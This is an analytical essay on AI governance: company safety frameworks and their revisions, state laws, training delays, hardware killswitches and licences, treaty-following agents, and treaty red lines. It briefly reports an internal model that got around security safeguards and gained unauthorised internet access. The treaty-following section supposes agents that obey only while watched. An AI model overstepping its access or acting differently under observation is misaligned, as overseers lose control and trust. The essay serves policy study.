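The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

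Google DeepMind made a looser promise in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It could therefore decline to adopt them without first identifying a careless competitor.

OpenAI's clause is better because using it would attract attention. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the last one only requires its safeguards to be stricter than the other developer's. If two companies had safeguards worth 10 on some scale and a third released a similar model with safeguards worth 2, the first two could both drop to 3 and still be stricter than the third. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk would have to prevent this, and a company could argue that the third developer had already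 created most of that risk.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that a company that paused alone would fall behind, leaving the least careful developers to set the pace and Anthropic unable to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

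Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. By the time a longer laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. The company also cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security "currently not possible".

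Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said that he felt this pressure, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The strongest argument for the change is that a severe penalty that depends on the company's own assessment may distort the assessment without changing what the company builds.

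Karnofsky also argues that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose good binding commitments, and that bad ones divert effort from more useful work. He says he always expected the policy to change a lot, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Many people did have the impression that the policy was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself to the policy. He agrees that the old policy was unworkable, but thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz would rather the company abandon the promise openly than quietly, but he objects that people had relied on it and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder.

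Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think it was better for Anthropic to drop its promise openly than to pause and fall behind, or to use its escape clause while playing down the added risk. They value the new risk reports, particularly because they cover models Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They also think a company that blames a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation.

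The critics are right that Anthropic broke a promise in the sense that matters for credibility. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, but a promise to pause gives others little reason to rely on it if the company can withdraw it when pausing looks unattractive. Karnofsky and GovAI's researchers may still be right that keeping the promise would have done more harm than good. This is the problem Kydland and Prescott described, in which a policy that was best to promise in advance may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out.

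The old policy had some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place without too great a burden. It dropped the promise when it expected the safeguards for the next levels to be far more burdensome. A small penalty for dropping a promise would produce the same pattern, since it is enough to make a company accept moderate burdens but not a long pause.

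### Moving the threshold instead

Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times in less than three years. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The trust cannot veto the changes. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

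Some of the smaller revisions changed what would trigger a commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it activated ASL-3 later that month. It argued that the dangers at that level came mainly from misuse of the model, not from employees stealing it. That may well be correct, but the timing made it look as if the company had adjusted the requirement to fit its security.

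The threshold for automated research has moved as well. In February 2026, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By July, Anthropic would count it as crossed in either of two cases:

- AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Overall progress had doubled, plausibly because of AI, and seemed likely to speed up further.

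If AI tools doubled the pace of research while other obstacles halved it, the overall pace would stay the same, and this would not count as doubled progress under the July wording. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which is a sensible reason for the change. But the "highly capable" label depends on this threshold, so the change can also delay when the promises about competitors begin to apply.

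Not every revision loosened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The May version counts weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19, while the February version counted only those that could cause far more. But Anthropic also narrowed the kind of help a model must give in the May version, so it is unclear whether that change loosened or tightened the policy overall.

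### What California and New York add

SB 53 turns part of this voluntary practice into a legal duty. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose largely the same duties from January 2027.

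Neither law stops a company from weakening its framework. A developer that wants to release a model its framework forbids can change the framework first, release the model the next day and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. Releasing the model without changing the framework would break the law, so the two statutes deter companies from secretly departing from their frameworks more than from openly weakening them.

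The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company would probably worry more about a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and the documents it might reveal, than about the fine.

The legal duty to follow a framework may also not cover a company's most ambitious promises. Anthropic meets its statutory obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic can therefore break a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy without violating that duty. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not safely claim to be keeping a promise it had abandoned. Even so, a company has good reason to put its firmest promises in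 a voluntary policy, which the state cannot enforce.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a delay that it presented as its own choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out principles for legislation and some steps the company was taking on its own. The main training run for its next model will start in January instead of November, and Amodei wants to use the delay of six weeks or more to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

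*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), who reports the figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so it can start the training run with better methods.

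Both can be right, because a delay can be expensive for one company and hardly slow the field. The forecast also leaves out much of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal, the delay has some value even if equally capable models arrive at almost the same time.

The delay is a stronger commitment than most promises because Anthropic has already lost time to it. Starting early would save the company a few weeks at most and embarrass Amodei in front of his staff. But outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's security and alignment meet its own standard, and the delay does not oblige it to wait before the following model. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay is probably costly enough to meet that condition, but hardly long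 enough.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates the effects if developers kept to such a wait throughout the period when AI is automating AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
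|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The short wait could therefore matter more than the six-week delay, but only if Anthropic repeats it for every model. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it could stop without breaking a promise. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Nobody outside Anthropic would normally see how it uses an unreleased model, but the evaluators it has begun to embed, who have access similar to an employee's, might notice if it cheated.

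Amodei rejects a general pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This resembles the 2023 promise but without the thresholds. Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition had been met, so it could continue without visibly breaking its word.

OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Early that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Rivals cannot plan around a delay that the company may shorten, extend or never repeat.

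### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as people became more capable, in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

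They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. An agreed limit could set the lowest perplexity that any model may reach. Unlike a compute threshold, this would account for better algorithms, because a model that learned more from the same computation would predict text better.

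Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his response to the proposal, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at writing code or solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could also adjust a finished model to predict text slightly worse while keeping its other skills.

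These objections rule out perplexity as the only measure. It could still be useful for the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, if the parties had separate limits on later training.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. Abandoning that pledge would look terrible, but OpenAI could claim to be keeping it as long as it insisted that people were still in control. The proposal for limits is even easier to drop, since OpenAI has not committed to a numerical limit and other developers have not agreed to one. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

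That fairly describes OpenAI's present obligations, but a signed agreement would be different, because a company that exceeded an agreed limit would free its competitors to do the same and could lose more from their progress than it gained from its own. The companies would first have to decide who sets the limit and who may raise it. If each could raise its own limit whenever it felt more confident about safety, the agreement would be as easy to rewrite as their existing policies.

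## Making exit costly without freezing the rules

A shared limit on AI is easier to rely on if any member that leaves faces a severe penalty, and the members can still make the limit easy to change by agreement. For example, the United States and China could agree on a procedure that lets them change a compute cap within a week, and also arrange for either country to lose its data centres if it withdraws.

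### Switches, licences and foreign data centres

Scher and colleagues name three devices that could make leaving expensive even for the United States or China, though they left all three out of their draft:

| Device | What each side hands over | What happens if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual killswitches | The power to shut off its chip clusters permanently | The other side shuts them off |
| Multiparty licences | Sole control over its new chips, which need continuing approval from several governments | The others stop approving, and the chips stop working |
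| Infrastructure in third countries | Physical possession of key facilities | The host country confiscates or destroys them |

None of these devices needs to contain the treaty's rules, so the parties could change the cap without changing the hardware. The draft allows only the Executive Council to deactivate chips remotely, and the United States and China could each veto a shutdown of its own chips there. A mutual killswitch would remove that veto.

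A government that planned to leave could disconnect its chips before anyone triggered the switch. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place. His chips would instead stop unless somebody kept renewing their permission to run:

1. Thousands of small circuits, spread throughout the chip, each generate a random number.
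2. The chip's owner sends these numbers to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuers approve by signing the numbers with secret keys. Each signature works for one number only, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.
4. Each circuit checks its signature and adds to an allowance, which falls with every operation.
5. At zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls, such as the routing of data.

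Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. The design only works for new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, that could be ready within a year and would ideally run on chips already sold. Petrie warns that sophisticated attackers might defeat firmware by exploiting a single weak point.

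Moving data centres abroad needs no new technology, but both sides have to trust the host. A departing state could bribe or threaten the host, and the host could demand favours from both sides in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues take their estimates of development time from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which covers on-chip controls in general, not just killswitches. Ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, and weaker ones only months. Producing new chips with the controls might take four years, though Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

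These figures are probably too optimistic for a device meant to prevent exit. They are based on the assumption that a state attacks the controls in secret and fears getting caught. A state that has announced its departure can take its chips apart openly, with its best engineers. Petrie treats this as the more ambitious case for his design.

### False alarms and coercion

In the earlier example of a government trying to detect cheating, only 47% of alarms were correct. If governments used killswitches on that evidence, more than half of the shutdowns would permanently disable the chips of a country that had complied, including chips doing permitted work such as running existing models for hospitals. That country could retaliate with its own killswitch, so both countries might lose most of their AI capacity because of one mistake.

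A mistaken refusal to renew a licence does less damage, because the issuers can correct it. A data centre that went two weeks without a licence would lose about 4% of its yearly computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which chips without a valid licence could run at reduced capacity instead of stopping.

Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop the chips at once. He also wants backup keys in several places, because losing every key would disable the chips for good. But long licences help a state that is leaving the agreement. Even on a one-day licence, 100,000 H100s could do 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than eight times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

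Governments might also threaten a shutdown to get their way. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see some value in this, since countries that are behind in AI could press the leading countries to slow down or share technology. But a government could use the same threat in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

How easily governments can misuse licences depends on how many of them have to sign. Suppose five governments hold keys and each always signs for its own chips. In a year when one of them complies with the treaty, each of the other four has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign. If it leaves, each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the results are:

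| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown after exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 18.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 4 | Under 0.001% | 65.6% |
| 1 | Impossible | 0% | 0% |

Three or four signatures would work well here, although two close allies would probably refuse or sign together. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, to prevent abuse, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. That would protect small countries from a hostile neighbour, but the list would presumably include the United States and China, and each could keep licensing its own chips after leaving.

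If only the United States and China held keys, either each could stop the other's chips or neither could. For a middle option, they would need to give keys to other governments, and both would have to believe that those governments would not simply side with the rival.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious device. Manufacturers would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could enforce rules on how the owner uses the chip. The power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the owner to a group of states.

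Aarne and Petrie consider a treaty in which the chips accept new rules only if all or most member governments have signed them. The chips might, for example, block training above a compute threshold unless the model passes certain safety checks. A government could not suddenly remove the restrictions from its chips by withdrawing. It could still leave gradually by manufacturing chips without them, but the other members would have time to react.

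Unlike a plain licence, this device also makes the content of the rules harder to change. It creates a new risk that one government might secretly find a way to unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign any change that would free its rival's. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement is likely to be more stable if the chips only verify what their owners are doing. If one side then defects, the other can respond in kind immediately.

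A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that preserving the current balance of power is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the first state to defect wins 75% of the races that don't end in catastrophe, defecting is worth

1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − c),

where c is the chance of catastrophe. The state does better to stay in the agreement if c is above 11%. But if its rival's chips remained locked and its chance of winning rose to 90%, c would have to be above 26% to keep it in.

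### AI agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes building the commitment into AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A government's agents would follow its instructions except when that would breach a designated treaty, so the government would give up the ability to use them for violations. This could matter a great deal as agents take over more official work, because they are less likely than human staff to object or leak. The article cites experiments in which machines obeyed requests to cheat much more often than people did.

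Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, compare plausible readings of them and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse and could suggest another way to do the job.

The agents could interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention's general rules or under special rules written for them. The general rules require them to consider how governments have applied the treaty, and a government could plant false evidence online about how it was applied to influence them. Each government would also want its own agents to interpret ambiguous provisions in its favour.

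A special tribunal could settle such questions, including questions about hypothetical cases. Its rulings would let the agents' behaviour change without an amendment, which would reduce the risk of locking them into one text. But if the tribunal strayed too far from what the governments wanted, they might leave.

Agents can handle amendments as long as each knows which version binds its government. The article leaves open how withdrawal should work. An agent that followed the whole treaty would presumably follow its withdrawal clause too, and would stop refusing once the notice period ended. The device is therefore better at preventing secret breaches than at deterring lawful exit. A government could also retrain or replace its agents, so the other parties need a way to check whether it has.

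The article suggests that inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered an approved model, or that agents could connect through a certified server that audited a random sample of their legal judgements. Parties would also have to make sure that each new generation of models remained bound by the treaty. None of these checks would reveal unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre, and an agent might obey the treaty only while someone was watching. The article accepts that today's agents are too unreliable for the scheme.

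### Benefits, bonds and domestic law

Members can also deter exit without new technology. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally allow sales of AI chips to each other and refuse sales to outsiders. They could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely. A state that left would lose these benefits whatever the current cap was, so the threat of losing them doesn't hinder amendments.

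The loss would take effect slowly, because the state could keep using its existing chips for a few years. Chipmaking equipment lasts longer, so the draft requires the Executive Council's consensus before anyone sells it, even to another member. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Even the United States would therefore have something to lose if its suppliers were willing to cut it off.

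A simpler option is reciprocity, where the other members stop complying if one leaves. This deters a state that benefits from its rivals' restraint and doesn't expect to win a race. But it is a poor way to enforce a ban on superintelligence, because the punishment for leaving would be that more countries build it.

A bond is a deposit that a member forfeits to the others as compensation if it leaves. A neutral custodian would have to hold the money and decide whether to release it, probably while each side accused the other of breaking the agreement first. The sum might also be too small to stop a member from leaving. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine.

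Domestic law can keep a rule in force after a government has left the treaty. The United States passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a president who withdrew from the convention would still need Congress to repeal the statute. Scher and colleagues propose that each member set up or empower an agency to penalise forbidden research and stay in contact with researchers in related fields. The agency's staff would have reasons to defend the rules because their expertise and jobs would depend on them. Such domestic measures would restrain a government only where officials and courts can resist its leaders.

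A domestic statute can also fall behind the treaty. If Congress copied a compute cap into law and the treaty's technical body later lowered the cap, American companies would still only have to meet the old one. Congress could write that the law follows the current cap, but American courts might not enforce later changes. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the Montreal Protocol parties' decisions about the pesticide methyl bromide were not binding as American law.

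### When the lock is harder to change than the law

The most serious objection to technical locks is that they can entrench a rule more deeply than any legal text. Suppose a new disease is spreading and a government wants to train a model above the cap to look for treatments. Under an ordinary treaty, it could interpret an exemption generously, or breach the cap and defend its decision afterwards. If its chips enforce the cap, it needs other governments' signatures to train the model, and a hostile government could refuse to sign.

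Supporters can rightly answer that a government could use the same freedom to reinterpret the cap when there was no emergency. But this justifies the lock only if false emergencies are a bigger danger than real ones. The objection is much weaker against licences that contain no rules, because issuers could keep renewing them while lawyers argued about the exemption.

Another reply is to make locks lapse unless the parties renew them, but then the rules must settle what the chips do after a lapse. Petrie's chips stop, so a disagreement over renewal would shut them down. If they became unrestricted instead, a party could escape the rules by stalling, as it can with a treaty that lapses.

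The chips could instead fall back to a basic level of permitted use. Aarne and Petrie suggest the chips might always allow any computation in small clusters, and any workload the authorities had once approved, such as running a model they considered safe. This would keep hospitals and businesses running during a dispute. But if testers later found that an approved model could help someone build a biological weapon, the authorities could not withdraw permission to run it on those chips. Better algorithms would also let people do more and more with a small cluster.

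Even if a chip's lock contains no rules, it determines who controls the chip. Petrie would permanently build the keys that verify signatures into the circuits, so that nobody could tamper with them. If India became a leading AI power and the members wanted to give it a say over licences, existing chips would not accept its signature. The members would have to wait for new chips or persuade a government that already held a key to act on India's behalf.

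## Which AI rules should be made hard to change

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than ordinary rules of the same kind. Chip keys that nobody can replace, like the ones Petrie proposes, are an extreme form of entrenchment. Requiring a large majority or giving each party a veto are milder forms. Entrenchment protects mistaken rules as firmly as sound ones, so drafters need a way to identify the few rules worth entrenching.

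### Five tests

The World Economic Forum (2025) lists three desirable properties of a red line, a prohibition that is meant to hold whatever the benefits. The line should be clear, the conduct should be obviously unacceptable, and the ban should apply consistently across places and times. A ban could have all three and still work perfectly well as an ordinary law. The case for entrenching it is strong only if it passes five tests:

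1. The harm is irreversible. If people can undo it, a legislature can respond after the fact.
2. New evidence is unlikely to change the judgement behind the rule.
3. Drafters can state the rule without a technical number that will go out of date.
4. Others can detect a breach.
5. Somebody will be strongly tempted to abandon the rule. Otherwise an ordinary law would survive anyway.

A rough formula shows how the tests fit together. Entrenchment is worthwhile if

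(a − b) × H > m × d × c.

On the left, a is the yearly chance that politicians wrongly drop the rule if it is an ordinary law, b is that chance if the rule is entrenched, and H is the harm from dropping it. On the right, m is the yearly chance that the rule turns out to be mistaken, d is how many extra years entrenchment then keeps it in force, and c is the harm the mistaken rule does in each of those years.

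Suppose entrenchment cuts the chance of a wrongful repeal from 2% to 0.5% a year, such a repeal would do 1,000 units of harm, and correcting a mistake takes ten extra years, with 20 units of harm in each. The left side is then 15 and the right side is 200m, so entrenchment is worthwhile if m is below 7.5%. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons might have an m of 1%. A compute cap that becomes less restrictive every year as algorithms improve could easily have an m of 50%, and entrenching its numerical limit would then do almost seven times as much harm as good.

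Entrenchment achieves less when violations are hard to detect, because a government that can cheat secretly has no need to repeal the rule. Temptation can also be too large for entrenchment to work. In the earlier worked example, temptations ten times larger exceeded the exit cost. Entrenchment helps most when the temptation would defeat an ordinary rule but not an entrenched one.

### Six candidates

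The ratings below are rough judgements, and people who are more or less worried about AI would change some of them.

| Rule | Irreversible harm | Settled judgement | No ageing number | Detectable breach | Strong temptation | Entrench it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | In a crisis | Yes |
| No AI help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tests are separate | In released models | Moderate | Yes, but not the tests |
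| No autonomous weapons without human control | Yes, for the victims | Disputed | Yes | Hardly | Very strong | A narrow core |
| No uncontrolled self-replication | Possibly | Mostly | Yes | Perhaps too late | Moderate | Yes |
| Compute cap | Possibly | No | No | In large data centres | Very strong | The purpose, not the number |
| Licensing duties | Rarely | No | Seldom | Yes | Moderate | No |

Violations of the ban on AI control of nuclear launch would be hard to detect, since no state will let rivals inspect its command software. The ban is still a good candidate for a rule that is hard to change, because it would do so little harm if it turned out to be mistaken. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though only in a political statement. A government would be tempted to break the ban if it feared a first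 strike. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. It kept a small crew in the chain of command, but a frightened government might remove such a crew.

A ban on AI help with biological weapons can be permanent, but testers have to decide whether a model gives meaningful help, and their tests go out of date. Within three years, Anthropic's models became too capable for its quick tests of biological knowledge.

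Self-replication means an AI system copying itself, possibly onto computers that its developers don't control. Few people would want that, so the main temptation is to save money on precautions. Licensing duties fail most of the tests for making a rule hard to change, though that doesn't make them bad rules. Nobody yet knows which audits and reports reduce risk the most, and legislators should be free to revise the requirements as they learn.

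### Who has proposed red lines

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched during the UN General Assembly that September. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

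The organisers' examples cover both uses of AI, such as delegating nuclear launch authority to it or using it for mass surveillance, and things AI systems can do, such as replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. The campaign does not endorse any particular prohibition and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It wants any treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

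Several of the examples may be sensible rules, but they would be poor candidates for entrenchment because someone would have to keep revising how to apply them. One would ban AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, so what it covers would depend on how good the defenders are that year. Another depends on whether a system persuades people better than human experts do.

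The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, and report that the same six areas of risk came up independently in every workshop they held. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because people who attend workshops on red lines tend to favour having some, and because it is much easier to agree on areas of risk than on the wording of a rule.

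The UN's human rights chief asked for something similar in *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), his speech opening the Human Rights Council's session on 7 September 2026. He said that "at a minimum" the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains should unite around agreed red lines, and he also wanted independent verification. He did not list the red lines, although he separately supported an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. His choice of countries makes sense because those that supply the chips and machines could impose serious consequences for breaking a red line.

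### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies came to depend on it. In October 1995, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against blinding lasers. By then, a Chinese company had begun marketing a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army was developing its own. The US Department of Defense had renounced weapons designed to blind people that September, shortly before the final negotiations.

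The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It defines serious disability as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. Although technical, this threshold describes human eyesight, so it doesn't become outdated as a compute threshold does. Drafters of AI rules can also base thresholds on harm to people. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

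The ban was also narrow. Armies kept lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and the protocol does not cover blindness that results incidentally from lawful uses. Armies gave up little, which helps explain why they agreed to the ban and why none has made wide use of blinding lasers since.

Autonomous weapons are a much harder case. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes them as already in use and spreading fast. Türk cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and that Ukraine had field-tested such weapons too. A drone that needs no operator keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and an army that gave up such drones would lose that advantage. The laser protocol is a better precedent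 for bans on uncontrolled self-replication or AI control of nuclear launch, because no army or company relies on either yet.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention for more than ten years. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chairman told a preparatory meeting that the report characterises the weapons, requires human judgement and control, and contains measures on risk and accountability.

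The wording had weakened by then. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), applied its prohibitions to the design and development of the weapons as well as their use, and called for due regard to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version cut the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, along with those to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes.

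The ICRC had wanted a stricter text. In ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed two additions:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents a person.
- A limit to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

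The first addition is the narrow core that would be best to entrench. Engineers can establish what a weapon's sensors and software are built to recognise more easily than whether a commander exercised enough judgement. Compliance would still be hard to verify on a battlefield, because a software update could change the target profile.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. An expert group would have met for 25 days in 2027 and submitted a draft to that year's annual meeting, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The proposal contained no prohibitions of its own and would have built on the September report.

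The decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which works by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text on the table changed during the final week:

| When | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
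| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028, after which governments will decide whether the result should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents.

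By September, a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128) supported negotiations, and in November the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This support made no difference because the convention requires consensus. Making change difficult protects whatever is already in place, which in this case is the absence of a ban.

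Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997 after the same convention had failed to ban them. That produced a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not join, and several members have now left because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons without those three countries could still help to stigmatise the weapons, but its members would again be giving up weapons that those countries could keep.

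### Binding other people

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic argument for entrenchment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them. A society might similarly use a constitution to protect itself from future temptations.

Elster later doubted the comparison, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as rival groups and later generations. A society also has nobody outside it to hold it to its rules, unlike Ulysses, whose crew kept him tied to the mast.

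Article V of the US Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Delegates from the Deep South had demanded protection for the trade as a condition of joining the union. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The clause lasted that long because its supporters had bargaining power, and the country would have been better off without it.

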